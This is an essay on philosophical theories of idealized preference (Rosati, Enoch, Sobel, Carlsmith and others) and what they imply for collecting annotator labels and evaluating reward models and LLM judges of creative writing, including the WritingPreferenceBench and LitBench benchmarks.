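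The parliament is hard to believe as a definition of what is good for someone. It would be strange if gamelan were good for Helen *because* most of a group of imaginary Helens voted for it. The vote is more appealing as evidence, since most people deciding how to spend a year would like to know what several versions of themselves with different experiences would recommend. But if the simulations were detailed enough to have feelings, the AI would have obligations to them too.

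### Caring about different things

The philosopher Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), the first is that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and an advisor's wishes may not. For example, if someone freely points out her friends' faults, her advisor needs empathy to understand fully how this makes them feel. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

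Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) gives a musical example. David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. With full information, he might become a music fan and want his actual self to go. But the actual David may have no feeling for music at all, and Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that going would be good for him. Even his becoming a fan might not show that going would be good for him, since some fans enjoy the atmosphere of concerts more than the music.

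The example is less decisive than it looks, because pineapple could have been good for Sobel even though he had no desire for it before tasting it. Whether the advisor should send David to the festival probably depends on how long he would take to respond to it. If one evening would win him over, the advisor has a good reason to send him, but if he would need three years of study, the advisor is recommending an evening that would please someone else.

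In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that full information changes what people want in beneficial ways, so these changes don't undermine its authority. He also counts personal ideals among a person's existing motivations. Someone who already wishes to be a better listener therefore has a reason of their own to care what a better listener would choose. This is persuasive for Ruth if she wants to be able to read Faulkner, but less so for David, who has no such ideal. Calling the changes beneficial also assumes some standard of benefit other than his present wishes.

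Rosati wasn't sure how strong the objection was. Shemmer reports that she allowed that the advisor needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its point of view addresses the concerns that led us to seek advice. She also worried that a process drastic enough to inform someone fully might give them character traits that nobody should defer to.

We can't deal with this by requiring the advisor to be benevolent because, as Shemmer points out, that would be circular, since benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being. He proposes instead that an advisor shouldn't give advice the person couldn't reasonably accept even in principle. Advice is acceptable in this sense if someone the person has good reason to trust could see its justification.

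In Shemmer's example, an advisor goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The advisor would like the actual person to convert too, but that person has no good reason to. Helen's two rankings are similar, because nothing she learns about music requires her to prefer either quartets or gamelan. A friend who knows both could justify telling her that either is worth a year's attention, but would find it much harder to justify telling her to avoid gamelan because another version of Helen hears it as out of tune.

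### An advisor without a character

Rosati's second objection is that the idea of a fully informed advisor may be incoherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither flavor changes the person who eats it. But someone deciding whether to be attentive and sympathetic to other people or stubbornly obtuse is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to give up. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain kind of person. As Norlin explains the argument, an advisor that could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

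Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that a fully informed advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. One possible reply is that people can easily compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream without tasting both at once, because they remember the first when they taste the second. An advisor with a very good memory might compare two lives the same way. But the same judge tastes both flavors, and Rosati's point was that the two lives produce two different judges.

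Mason also compared Hume's unprejudiced critic to a chameleon, since the critic takes on the outlook of each work's intended audience. This helps in comparing two quartets, because the critic hears both as someone familiar with quartets would and can say which is better. Comparing a quartet with a gamelan piece is harder. If the critic hears each as its greatest admirers do, both may sound wonderful, and the critic has no third outlook from which to rank them. Helen's two selves at least have preferences, because each has kept a bias that a perfect chameleon would lose.

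This suggests that Rosati's objection is a much bigger problem for some judgments of taste than for others. The operator story and the fault log are both very short stories in English, and one reader can learn to enjoy both without becoming a different person.

### How much information is enough?

Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it meant something like everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. She herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

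This limit makes the advisor much more recognizable. Ruth's advisor would be Ruth after a calm summer with the novel and some notes, and Ruth could easily see why that person's opinion mattered. The advisor also wouldn't need to live every possible life, so the objections about amnesia mostly disappear. But the limit is rather vague, because people can take in more as they learn. It also doesn't solve Helen's problem, since she can study the two kinds of music in either order.

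Fumagalli similarly gives up the theory based on complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, which he calls extreme and untenable, but defends one based on accurate information and considered judgment. How much information a person needs can vary with the person and the choice. He still intends this as an account of what welfare is, not only a way to estimate it. His main argument is that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to give people more of what matters to their welfare. That seems true, but it is hard to see how we would know it without some independent idea of welfare.

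His practical suggestions don't depend on settling this. He discusses a rule proposed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel. Under this rule, one option is clearly better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice changes with circumstances that don't affect welfare, such as how someone presents the options, the rule doesn't rank them unless one of the choices is a demonstrable mistake.

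Applied to Helen, the rule would leave quartets and gamelan unranked. It could still rank both above a recording she would dislike regardless of which music she studied first. It could also give a range for how much she values something instead of a single value. Suppose she would pay up to $15 for a gamelan concert if she had studied quartets first and up to $40 if she had started with gamelan. A $10 ticket is then worth buying in either case and a $50 ticket in neither, while the answer for a $25 ticket depends on which music she studied first.

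Somebody has to decide that the order of learning should not affect the answer. It is easy to accept that order shouldn't matter for an LLM judge that changes its verdict when the texts swap places. It is less obvious for Helen, because two years of study have changed what she enjoys, and the advice is partly about her enjoyment.

A definition of what is good for Helen can't have incompatible implications, though it could allow that some questions about her good have no answer. That wouldn't be absurd, since we would also be suspicious of a definition of "tall" that settled every case. The objections matter less if we only want to estimate what is good for her. Sobel's arguments show that no advisor could rank every possible life without error, but we don't need such an advisor to know that a day with a good book is better for most people than a day in severe pain.

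A developer could measure how much the order matters by randomly assigning beginners to one of the two orders and comparing their later choices. Suppose those who started with quartets choose a quartet recording over a gamelan one 80% of the time, and those who started with gamelan choose it 30% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives the quartet a lead of 1.39 in the first group and a deficit of 0.85 in the second. If the developer pools equal numbers from each group, the quartet wins 55% of the time and its lead is 0.20, which looks like near indifference even though each group has a clear preference. Reporting the two groups' results separately would be more honest, and collecting more data wouldn't remove the difference between them.

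The developer would also have to make sure that the assistant's predictions don't shape the tastes they are meant to predict. An assistant that predicts Helen will prefer quartets might recommend them first. After a year she would probably agree that quartets are better, and the prediction would count as correct. If the assistant had predicted gamelan and recommended that first, she would probably have come to prefer gamelan, and that prediction would have counted as correct too.

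## Why idealize, and by which procedure

Most of the standards so far replace people's actual reactions with the reactions they would have under better conditions. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what could justify this step for anyone who thinks that people's reactions make things good. In his example, you would want to check the time on a watch with a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a weak battery could make the watch wrong. But if the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and you would have no reason to charge the battery.

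The same question arises for a judge of stories. If the fault log is better than the operator story regardless of what anyone thinks, a patient, well-read judge is more likely to notice than a careless one. But if a judge's verdict is what makes the log better, it is unclear why the judge needs to be patient or well-read.

Enoch thinks this creates a dilemma for subjectivists, who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for that person. They can easily explain why actual desires should count, but people often want things that aren't good for them. In an example from Sobel, a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Subjectivists can avoid many such cases by counting informed desires instead. But the obvious reason to inform people is to help them discover what is good for them, which implies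 that it was good before they wanted it.

### Four ways to justify idealizing

Enoch considers four rationales for idealizing. The one he calls the natural answer, which works for the watch, is that better conditions make a judge more reliable. Only people who think verdicts track quality can give this answer, not those who think verdicts constitute it.

One could instead defend idealized theories by saying that they get the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could fit the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Sobel adds that getting the right answers can't be what attracted philosophers to full information. Nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want, so someone designing a theory to give the answers they wanted would hardly choose such an unpredictable judge.

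David Lewis appealed to how people already justify claims about value. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more afterwards. Enoch thinks we do this because we implicitly believe in independent values and think vivid imagination helps us detect them. A subjectivist denies that there are independent values, and so can't rely on a practice that depends on believing in them.

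The remaining option is to be revisionary, which means admitting that ordinary talk about value is confused and proposing a new concept that keeps the useful parts of the practice, such as checking our reactions by imagining things more fully. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't count against such a theory. This is a large concession, because Sobel points out that many of the best-known idealizers, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisionary.

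### The ice cream test

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best rationale for idealizing. In a careful test of which ice cream flavor someone likes best, the tester cleanses the person's palate between flavors, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order in case toothpaste spoils the first taste. The tester can do all this without knowing or caring which flavor the person will prefer.

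Here is an example with invented scores. With a clean palate, the person would give vanilla 7 and butter pecan 6, but toothpaste takes 2 points off whichever flavor they taste first. If vanilla comes first, it gets 5 and pecan gets 6, so pecan wins. If pecan comes first, it gets 4 and vanilla gets 7. Averaging the two orders gives vanilla 6 and pecan 5, which restores vanilla's one-point lead.

These precautions help the taster learn a fact that already exists, but that fact is about what eating each flavor is like, not which is better. Sobel argues that the same is true of informed desires in general. If you want something only because you have a false picture of it, you want the thing as you imagine it, not as it is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage, which she would not have with him. Subjectivists therefore have a reason of their own to prefer informed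 desires, which is that those desires are more genuinely for their objects.

This works well for one kind of disagreement about the phone-call stories. A reader who rejected the fault log as a mere list of times hasn't yet judged the story. Pointing out that the engineer keeps ringing home shows the reader what the story is, without assuming that they will like it.

Enoch also thinks actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist, because what is good for you has to engage you as you actually are. Sobel replies that if every actual desire counts, so do those that people find alien, such as a craving they wish they didn't have. People rarely feel that way about the desires they would have if they knew more.

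The philosopher Donald Hubin relies on people's actual desires. He counts only what they want for its own sake, and information helps them find the means to it. The ice cream taster may have wanted an enjoyable flavor all along, in which case she used the test to find one and her basic desires didn't change. This is simpler than idealizing, but Sobel notes that Enoch asks Hubin for a rationale too, since Hubin also counts only some desires.

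Enoch's reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again challenges philosophers who say that our responses determine what is good but then favor some of those responses over others. In this general form, the challenge is hard to dismiss. Sobel gives a good account of how informed desires differ from uninformed ones, but someone could accept that account and still ask why a desire that better fits its object should have more authority over what is good.

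### Does the test work for art?

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen thinks Sobel's reply covers at most one aspect of what is good for a person and has no prospect of extending to aesthetic value. That seems right, because the ice cream test shows only which flavor one person likes, and someone who makes a judgment of taste claims more than that. Sobel himself says subjectivism is far more contentious outside matters of mere taste.

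The test also leaves the taster's palate as it was. Rinsing away toothpaste only removes interference. A year of training changes the palate itself, and Hume's practice and comparison are more like that. An editor who has read two hundred stories that end on a dead line knows the ending is common and could tell the mourner so in one sentence. But the editor is also tired of the ending, and no single sentence would make the mourner tired of it too.

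Kauppinen's own rationale starts from the trouble people get into when they act on their immediate reactions. They end up with garish wallpaper, poor health or broken marriages, which they regret by their own standards. So they learn to step back, and to defer to people whose reactions cause less trouble. For Kauppinen, an ideal point of view is the one that most reliably avoids a particular kind of problem.

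Different problems call for different judges. An impartial spectator helps people with competing interests get along, an informed advisor helps a person avoid frustrating their own plans, and a critic like Hume's helps people avoid boredom and find more pleasure in works of imagination. In Kauppinen's example, a pop star called Lady Giga dresses brilliantly but is mean to her assistants. A good critic would endorse admiring her and an impartial spectator wouldn't, but neither would be mistaken. If Kauppinen is right, several of the philosophers' standards aren't competing, because they were designed for different problems.

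This answers Enoch's challenge, because you can regret your wallpaper without believing it was bad independently of anyone's reactions. Kauppinen also accepts that good critics with different temperaments may disagree, though he expects a lot of overlap. He would recommend *Crime and Punishment* to someone he knew little about, confident they would find it rewarding if they read it patiently and with an open mind.

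But if the purpose of judging art is to avoid boredom, it isn't obvious that we should want trained judges. Training has made the editor bored with stories that still delight the mourner. Kauppinen could reply that trained readers gain more pleasure than they lose. This may be true of people who read a lot, but it is an empirical claim that somebody would have to check.

### Color and the possibility of error

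Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, offers another rationale, which is that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do, and a theory needs idealization to allow for this. He proposes that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, were they rational, they would be disposed to do it because of that fact. All dispositions need suitable conditions to show. A brittle glass is still brittle when you tap it too gently to break it. Similarly, a story might have the power to move a reader who felt nothing because of a headache.

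In the talk *Normative reasons*, Jurjako models idealization on color. Even if being white just means looking white to people, a white wall under a red lamp is still white. We can distinguish the wall's color from how it looks now by specifying normal light and normal eyesight, without committing ourselves to colors that exist apart from viewers. This reasoning would help Hume, who compared beauty to the colors people see in daylight.

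Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to using the analogy with color in ethics. Seeing a color is a response to something in the object, but a responsible person appreciates a moral reason in light of many other considerations. Judgments of taste seem to include both kinds of response. Laughing at a joke is quite like seeing red, whereas deciding which of two stories deserves a prize usually involves weighing their qualities.

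The comparison with color also works partly because people agree about which lighting to judge color in. Hardly anybody thinks a red lamp shows a wall's real color, but sensible people could disagree about whether to judge a story after one reading or three. The need to allow for error doesn't settle which conditions to choose, because almost any idealization allows for error. If a story counted as good whenever I would like it after a blow to the head, my current judgment of it could easily be wrong.

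Jurjako's own condition is that the person is rational. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, accepts that this includes correcting errors of fact and reasoning, but says it is unclear what else it includes. A subjectivist who adds more could easily assume the values the theory was meant to explain. In his replies to critics, *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), Jurjako describes a thin idea of rationality, close to choosing effective means to one's ends. He deliberately leaves it somewhat open, so that people can refine and negotiate it, and he doesn't expect all rational people to agree.

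The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. He thinks subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The rationales above have different aims. Sobel wants people to have an accurate picture of their options, Jurjako wants to allow for mistakes, and Kauppinen wants to avoid practical trouble. These aims can conflict. For example, explaining the fault log to someone before they read it gives them a more accurate picture of the story but spoils the pleasure of working it out.

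### Carlsmith's question

A good reason to idealize doesn't tell us which procedure to use. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would have certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. He had been inclined to accept this view, but he worried that nothing determines which process is the right one.

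He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose instruction to maximize paperclips is written in a particular slot. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. People have a tangle of desires, habits and principles instead of a slot, and idealization has to turn these into something as definite as Clippy's instruction. We can't require the process to leave our values unchanged, because on this view our real values are whatever the process produces.

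Some of his examples show how much idealizers expect from the process. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without feelings, and learning this would correct his mistake. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Harriet wants a coworker to suffer, but wishes she didn't. It is much less clear what fact would let Francene decide which preference to drop, or let Harriet decide whether her wish should override her desire or the other way round.

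Full information may also require a mind very unlike ours. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. It prefers this world for reasons that Carlsmith's brain can't represent, though it suggests a comparison with abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

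On the view Carlsmith examines, the attitudes of an idealized version of you determine what is valuable, so there is no independent truth that one idealized version could be closer to than another. Everything depends on whether the process that produced that version was a good one. Carlsmith asks whether you would consult a galaxy-brained version of your dog before deciding to put the dog down. If you wouldn't, you need to explain why people are different.

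### Insight or manipulation?

The same problem can arise with an ordinary book. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too might regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it they would think it had shown them a better way to live. If their real values are those they would have after acquiring all relevant experience, we have to decide whether that experience includes reading this novel.

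He also describes a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good because it rewards their brains so strongly. We might call this addiction, but travel, good food and romantic love also change what people value partly by rewarding them, and most of us don't think these experiences merely distort our values.

One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, his having convinced you of a particular view is a poor reason to trust it. A developer could apply this test to readers' changes of taste.

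For example, suppose 40% of readers choose the fault log over the operator story, and 5% choose a garbled draft over the operator story. One group of readers gets an eloquent essay praising whichever text is being compared with the operator story, and another gets a plain note describing that text's contents.

| | Choose the fault log | Choose the garbled draft |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 5% |
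| Eloquent essay | 60% | 25% |
| Plain note | 60% | 5% |

The essay and the note have the same effect on the fault log. A Bradley–Terry model trained on either group's choices would give the log a lead of 0.41 over the operator story. But the essay also persuades 20% of readers to switch to the garbled draft, so it probably works largely through eloquence. The note helps the log but not the garbled draft, which has nothing in it for readers to find.

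This is a useful test, but not a definition of manipulation. Carlsmith points out that people's attachment to their hometowns and families is partly independent of content, since they would have loved a different hometown if they had grown up there. Many people probably love the songs of their teenage years for a similar reason, and it would be harsh to call that manipulation. The test can also miss real manipulation, because the egoist novel may succeed through what it says, so that no other message would have worked in its place.

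We normally distrust an orator who can convince people of anything because his success doesn't depend on whether his claims are true. If there is no independent truth about what to value, we need another reason to distrust him.

Some facts about a story don't depend on anyone's taste. Readers can check, for example, whether the engineer is ringing home. Changes of mind that depend on noticing such facts are the easiest to defend as insight, and they fit Sobel's rationale well. But two readers can notice everything in both stories and still weigh originality differently. If one of them is then persuaded to care more about originality, it is much harder to say whether that reader has learned something or merely changed.

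### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure: independently of the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealized attitudes.

If we ignore the person's attitudes, full information is the most plausible choice, because someone who has it isn't missing any facts. But it leaves many decisions open, because when facts can't settle what to want, having all of them doesn't help. The order in which people learn things may also matter, as it did for Helen.

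To fill these gaps, philosophers often appeal to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. This requires deciding how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions. The standards that work in science may not carry over. If simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, that reason doesn't apply where there is no independent truth to find.

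Other common requirements, such as empathy and calm, raise the same question. Carlsmith asks why we should trust a "cool hour" rather than a hot one. This question matters for taste, since Windsor thought people may appreciate some dance music best while intoxicated.

Using a person's actual attitudes to choose the procedure avoids imposing one on them. Yudkowsky does this in part when he appeals to the people we wish we were. But a person can be as conflicted about procedures as about stories. Ruth might wish to be someone who enjoys Faulkner and also someone who never reads out of duty. Which wish she favors could depend on her mood or on what she read last week, and asking her which mood to trust may raise the same problem again.

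It is also unclear why wishes about procedures should overrule everything else. If Ruth endorses a summer course as the best way to improve her taste, and then learns that it would destroy her love of thrillers, she might reasonably decide the course was a bad idea. Treating her first endorsement as final would prevent her from correcting it. Some people would even choose procedures that lock in their opinions before they have learned much.

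If we say that Ruth should use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized, we must first specify how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this proposal to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

It is too easy for a procedure to pass if we require only that it produce someone who approves of it. A person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may be very grateful for the brainwashing. We could instead have ten copies of Ruth check every step, thinking about it for a thousand years, but it's unclear why we should stop at ten copies or a thousand years, or who would check the copies.

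Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that most reasonable procedures would lead to similar results, and he also thinks some vagueness is harmless. Few of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Similarly, nearly any sensible way of improving readers would probably leave them preferring both phone-call stories to the garbled draft.

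According to a reply to Carlsmith, betting that idealization procedures will converge is risk-free only for people with no firm convictions. If the procedures agree, people gain by deferring to them. If they disagree, a beginner with no settled taste has little to lose, but Oliver could lose his love of Proust and Radiohead to a procedure that had no special authority.

### Who grants the authority?

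Carlsmith also thinks idealizing can make people too passive. On one view, something is good if you would believe it to be good with full information. If you already had full information and wondered whether pleasure is good, you would apply the view by checking whether you believe it is, but that is what you were trying to decide. At some point you have to make up your mind rather than predict what you would think.

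Carlsmith notes that this is less of a problem for theories based on desires, because desires can arise without our deciding to have them. It is probably less of a problem for enjoyment too, since a fully informed reader can read the fault log and find that they love it. But if they want to know whether it is *good*, and think this depends only on what they would judge it to be, they face the same circularity.

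Asking an LLM judge to answer as an ideal critic would raises a related problem, because the judge has to predict the reaction of a critic nobody has ever observed. If its developers then use its answers as their evidence of what an ideal critic would say, they have nothing to check those answers against.

One of Carlsmith's friends was upset by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. Even if he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, he can decide how to respond to that fact. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over us until we choose to give it that authority, and he compares this view to existentialism.

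He doesn't want to give up imaginary advisors. He sometimes consults a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but isn't much more intelligent than he is. He trusts it partly because it is limited. If the ghost made copies of itself, altered their minds and founded a civilization, he would still be curious about what they came to value, but he would be less inclined to defer to them as they became stranger.

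This fits advice about taste quite well. Ruth can believe she would love *The Sound and the Fury* after a summer of study and still decide to spend the summer on something else. But granting authority to an advisor doesn't make the advisor right about everything. Railton's Lonnie could decide to trust his craving for milk, and the milk would still make him sicker. Carlsmith accepts that people can make this kind of mistake, because Lonnie already wants to feel better.

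Carlsmith's conclusion is less reassuring when somebody else has influenced the person who grants the authority. If an app has offered Ruth nothing but thrillers for five years, she may willingly trust a version of herself who wants only thrillers. We would still want to know whether the app helped her discover her taste or manufactured it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't fully worked out his alternative, including how a choice could be more than arbitrary when there is no further standard to judge it by.

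### Choosing conditions for annotators

Developers face a small version of Carlsmith's question whenever they collect labels. They can idealize annotators by giving them more time to read, training them, or showing them each other's arguments. Here are invented results for the same 100 annotators under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Choose the operator story | Operator story's lead |
|---|---|---|
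| One quick reading | 60 | 0.41 |
| Two readings with no time limit | 48 | −0.08 |
| Two readings after a six-month writing course | 30 | −0.85 |
| Two readings and a discussion | 56 | 0.24 |

The results might differ for several reasons. On a second reading, some annotators might realize that the engineer is calling home. The writing course might make endings like the operator's seem overused. In the discussion, someone might describe losing touch with a sister, and the unfinished sentence might start to seem more important than the novelty of the log.

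Testing the reward models' accuracy won't identify the best conditions, because four models, each trained on one row, might predict new labels from their own row equally well. Asking the annotators probably won't help much either, because those who took the course may say it improved their judgment, and those who joined the discussion may say the same about the discussion. Carlsmith thinks this kind of self-approval is too easy to get.

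The rationales for idealizing give some guidance, but they support different rows. Sobel's supports a second reading, since it shows annotators what the stories actually contain. Kauppinen's might support the writing course if the model will serve people who read a lot of fiction and tire of familiar endings, but much less so if it will serve people like the mourner, who needs one story by Friday. The discussion could produce insight or mere conformity. The developer could check for conformity by testing whether a confident speaker can also win votes for the garbled draft.

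A developer could also record the conditions under which each annotator gave each label, and trust a verdict more if it stays the same across all four rows. Quick readings are the cheapest to collect, so a developer who never considers which conditions to use will probably train on labels from the first row.

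## Whose taste the training labels record

Datasets differ in who judged the texts at least as much as in how carefully the judges read them. One recent benchmark of creative writing uses labels from Reddit voters, and another uses labels from trained professionals. The two give nearly opposite results on whether ordinary reward models can judge stories.

### Professional raters

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in 51 categories from poems and love stories to eulogies and product manuals. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt, so that a judge couldn't pick winners just by spotting errors.

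Eleven professional annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored the texts from 0 to 3. To qualify, they had to critique sample texts in detail and show that they knew several genres. They also trained for eight hours, which included scoring 50 practice examples and discussing their disagreements. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts weren't too different in length. The agreement rule is weaker than it sounds, because two of the three must prefer the same text whenever none of them scores the texts as equal.

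These labels approximate the expert's verdict. The selection process covers several of Hume's five traits, including practice, comparison and good sense (through the written critiques). It didn't test directly for delicacy, as it could have by planting small flaws. Annotators practiced on examples with a consensus score, which teaches them to agree but not necessarily to judge well.

The scoring scale also ranks originality above craft. A text gets 3 for genuine creativity and 2 if it is well made but predictable. An annotator who applied these definitions strictly could give the fault log a 3 and the operator story a 2, however moving the operator story was. In English, the median winner scored 3 and the median loser 2, so a typical label records that one text was original and the other was competent but predictable.

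Four standard reward models, which give each text a single number, averaged 52.7% across the two languages, where guessing would get 50%. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The best result was 81.8% on English, from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that reasons in writing before choosing.

*Beyond Correctness* compares the best generative reward model's 81.8% with the standard models' average of 52.7%, but the three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages. On English, one of them scored 56.8%, below the 62.6% of RM-Mistral-7B, a standard model. On 1,200 pairs, a model that guessed would almost always score within 4 or 5 points of 50%, so RM-Mistral-7B had clearly learned something about these annotators' taste.

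Some of the other numbers may be unreliable. Two of the standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, although different companies developed them, which suggests a copying error. The standard models' scores on Chinese poetry range from 18.2% to 81.8%, but these percentages match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so the test set may have had only 11 pairs. On a set that small, a model that guessed would get either 2 or fewer right or 9 or more right about one time in fifteen.

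### Reddit votes

*LitBench* takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt, presumably by people, and the one with more upvotes wins. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs in which the winner led by less than 25%. Because an early story has longer to collect votes, they also required the winner to be the later of the two. Longer stories still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often.

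That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. The filtering made a difference. A small reward model trained on far more pairs, but without the timing rule, leveled off at about 65% accuracy. Another, trained without the length correction, reached 70% but strongly favored the longer story.

With the full filtering, the best Bradley–Terry reward model matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best LLM judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched them on 73%.

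These labels approximate the taste of the average rater in a self-selected, unscreened pool. Regular readers of the forum have practice with very short fiction and can compare several answers to one prompt, but it is more doubtful that they are free from prejudice. *LitBench* acknowledges that votes can depend on social dynamics, an author's reputation and the time of posting. An upvote can mean "I like it" as easily as "it is good", and a story with 14 upvotes counts as better than one with 10.

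The researchers identified features that differed between winning and losing stories. Winners more often had a protagonist's private thoughts, witty dialogue or warm family relationships, while losers more often had long explanations of an invented world. These features alone predicted 61.2% of the votes. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a joke, and that many losers felt dry. The operator story, in which a brother and sister remember their dog, would probably do well on this forum. The fault log has a twist, but some voters would find its list of times and line numbers too dry to read that far.

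It is unclear how far this taste extends beyond the forum. The researchers had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story it had picked as best only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 stories should differ widely in quality. The reward model also scored close to 50% on four of five benchmarks made up largely of edited AI drafts.

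### Why the benchmarks disagree

Standard reward models scored 78% on Reddit votes but 52.7% on the professionals' labels, probably mainly because the models tested had different training data. The *LitBench* models had learned from tens of thousands of votes on the same forum. The models in WritingPreferenceBench had learned from other data, and one of them, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics, so its poor results on English fiction are unsurprising. The low average shows that these models hadn't learned the annotators' taste, but a standard reward model might still be able to learn it.

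The two benchmarks also use different kinds of pairs. WritingPreferenceBench compares AI texts after removing the obviously faulty ones, while *LitBench* compares a forum story with a clearly more popular one. A large gap in popularity may be easier to predict than a difference between competent and creative writing. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a standard model on the professionals' labels and testing it on new pairs that the same professionals had scored.

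The benchmarks also seem to disagree about written reasoning. In *LitBench*, a generative reward model that only named the winner got 78%, and adding written reasoning lowered this to 72%. But the model learned its reasoning from explanations by GPT-4.1, which matched only 70% of the votes as a judge. Learning to reason like a weaker judge could easily make a model worse, so this isn't much evidence against reasoning in general.

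WritingPreferenceBench doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. Its best model reasons before choosing, but so does another model of the same size that scored 25 points lower on English. LLM judges with stronger reasoning abilities were hardly any more accurate than the other LLM judges.

In a cleaner comparison, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs to newer judges, showing each pair in both orders (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*). Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% with its reasoning mode off and 63.9% with it on. The difference could be a small real benefit or chance. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% on the same pairs, so a more capable general model isn't necessarily closer to these annotators' taste.

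### Noise, factions and individual taste

Neither benchmark explains why its raters disagree with each other. Suppose 100 people compare the operator story with the fault log, and 66 choose the operator story. They then compare another tender story with another restrained one, and 66 choose the tender story again. At least three different causes could produce these results:

- Noise: everyone wavers, and has a 66% chance of choosing the tender story each time.
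- Factions: 66 people always prefer tender stories, and 34 always prefer restrained ones.
- Stable individual taste: everyone has a firm preference about each pair, but for personal reasons that don't carry over to the next. One reader's grandmother worked at a telephone exchange, for example, and another has just lost a dog.

| Cause | Give the same answer when asked again | Choose the restrained story in both pairs |
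|---|---|---|
| Noise | 55% | 12 people |
| Factions | 100% | 34 people |
| Stable individual taste | 100% | 12 people |

Asking people the same question twice shows whether they waver or consistently disagree with each other, but it doesn't distinguish factions from stable individual taste. To tell those apart, researchers also have to ask the same people about several similar pairs. Averaging more votes helps a developer reduce noise from wavering raters, but if there are factions, it only measures their sizes more precisely. If taste is stable but individual, the developer needs information about each person. Most real groups probably have a mix of noise, factions and individual taste.

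### Two panels of designers

Experts disagree a lot too. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare posters, logos, social media posts and other designs by four image models. The designers had 4 to 10 years of experience and earned about $90 an hour. They judged the designs on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with a separate set of 80 prompts for each criterion.

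The labels approximate the expert's verdict. Zhu and colleagues chose practiced designers, and guarded against one kind of prejudice by hiding which model had made each image. Asking designers to judge typography separately from color might also bring out delicacy, the ability to tell such qualities apart. But each criterion had its own prompts, so nobody can check whether a designer told the two apart in the same poster.

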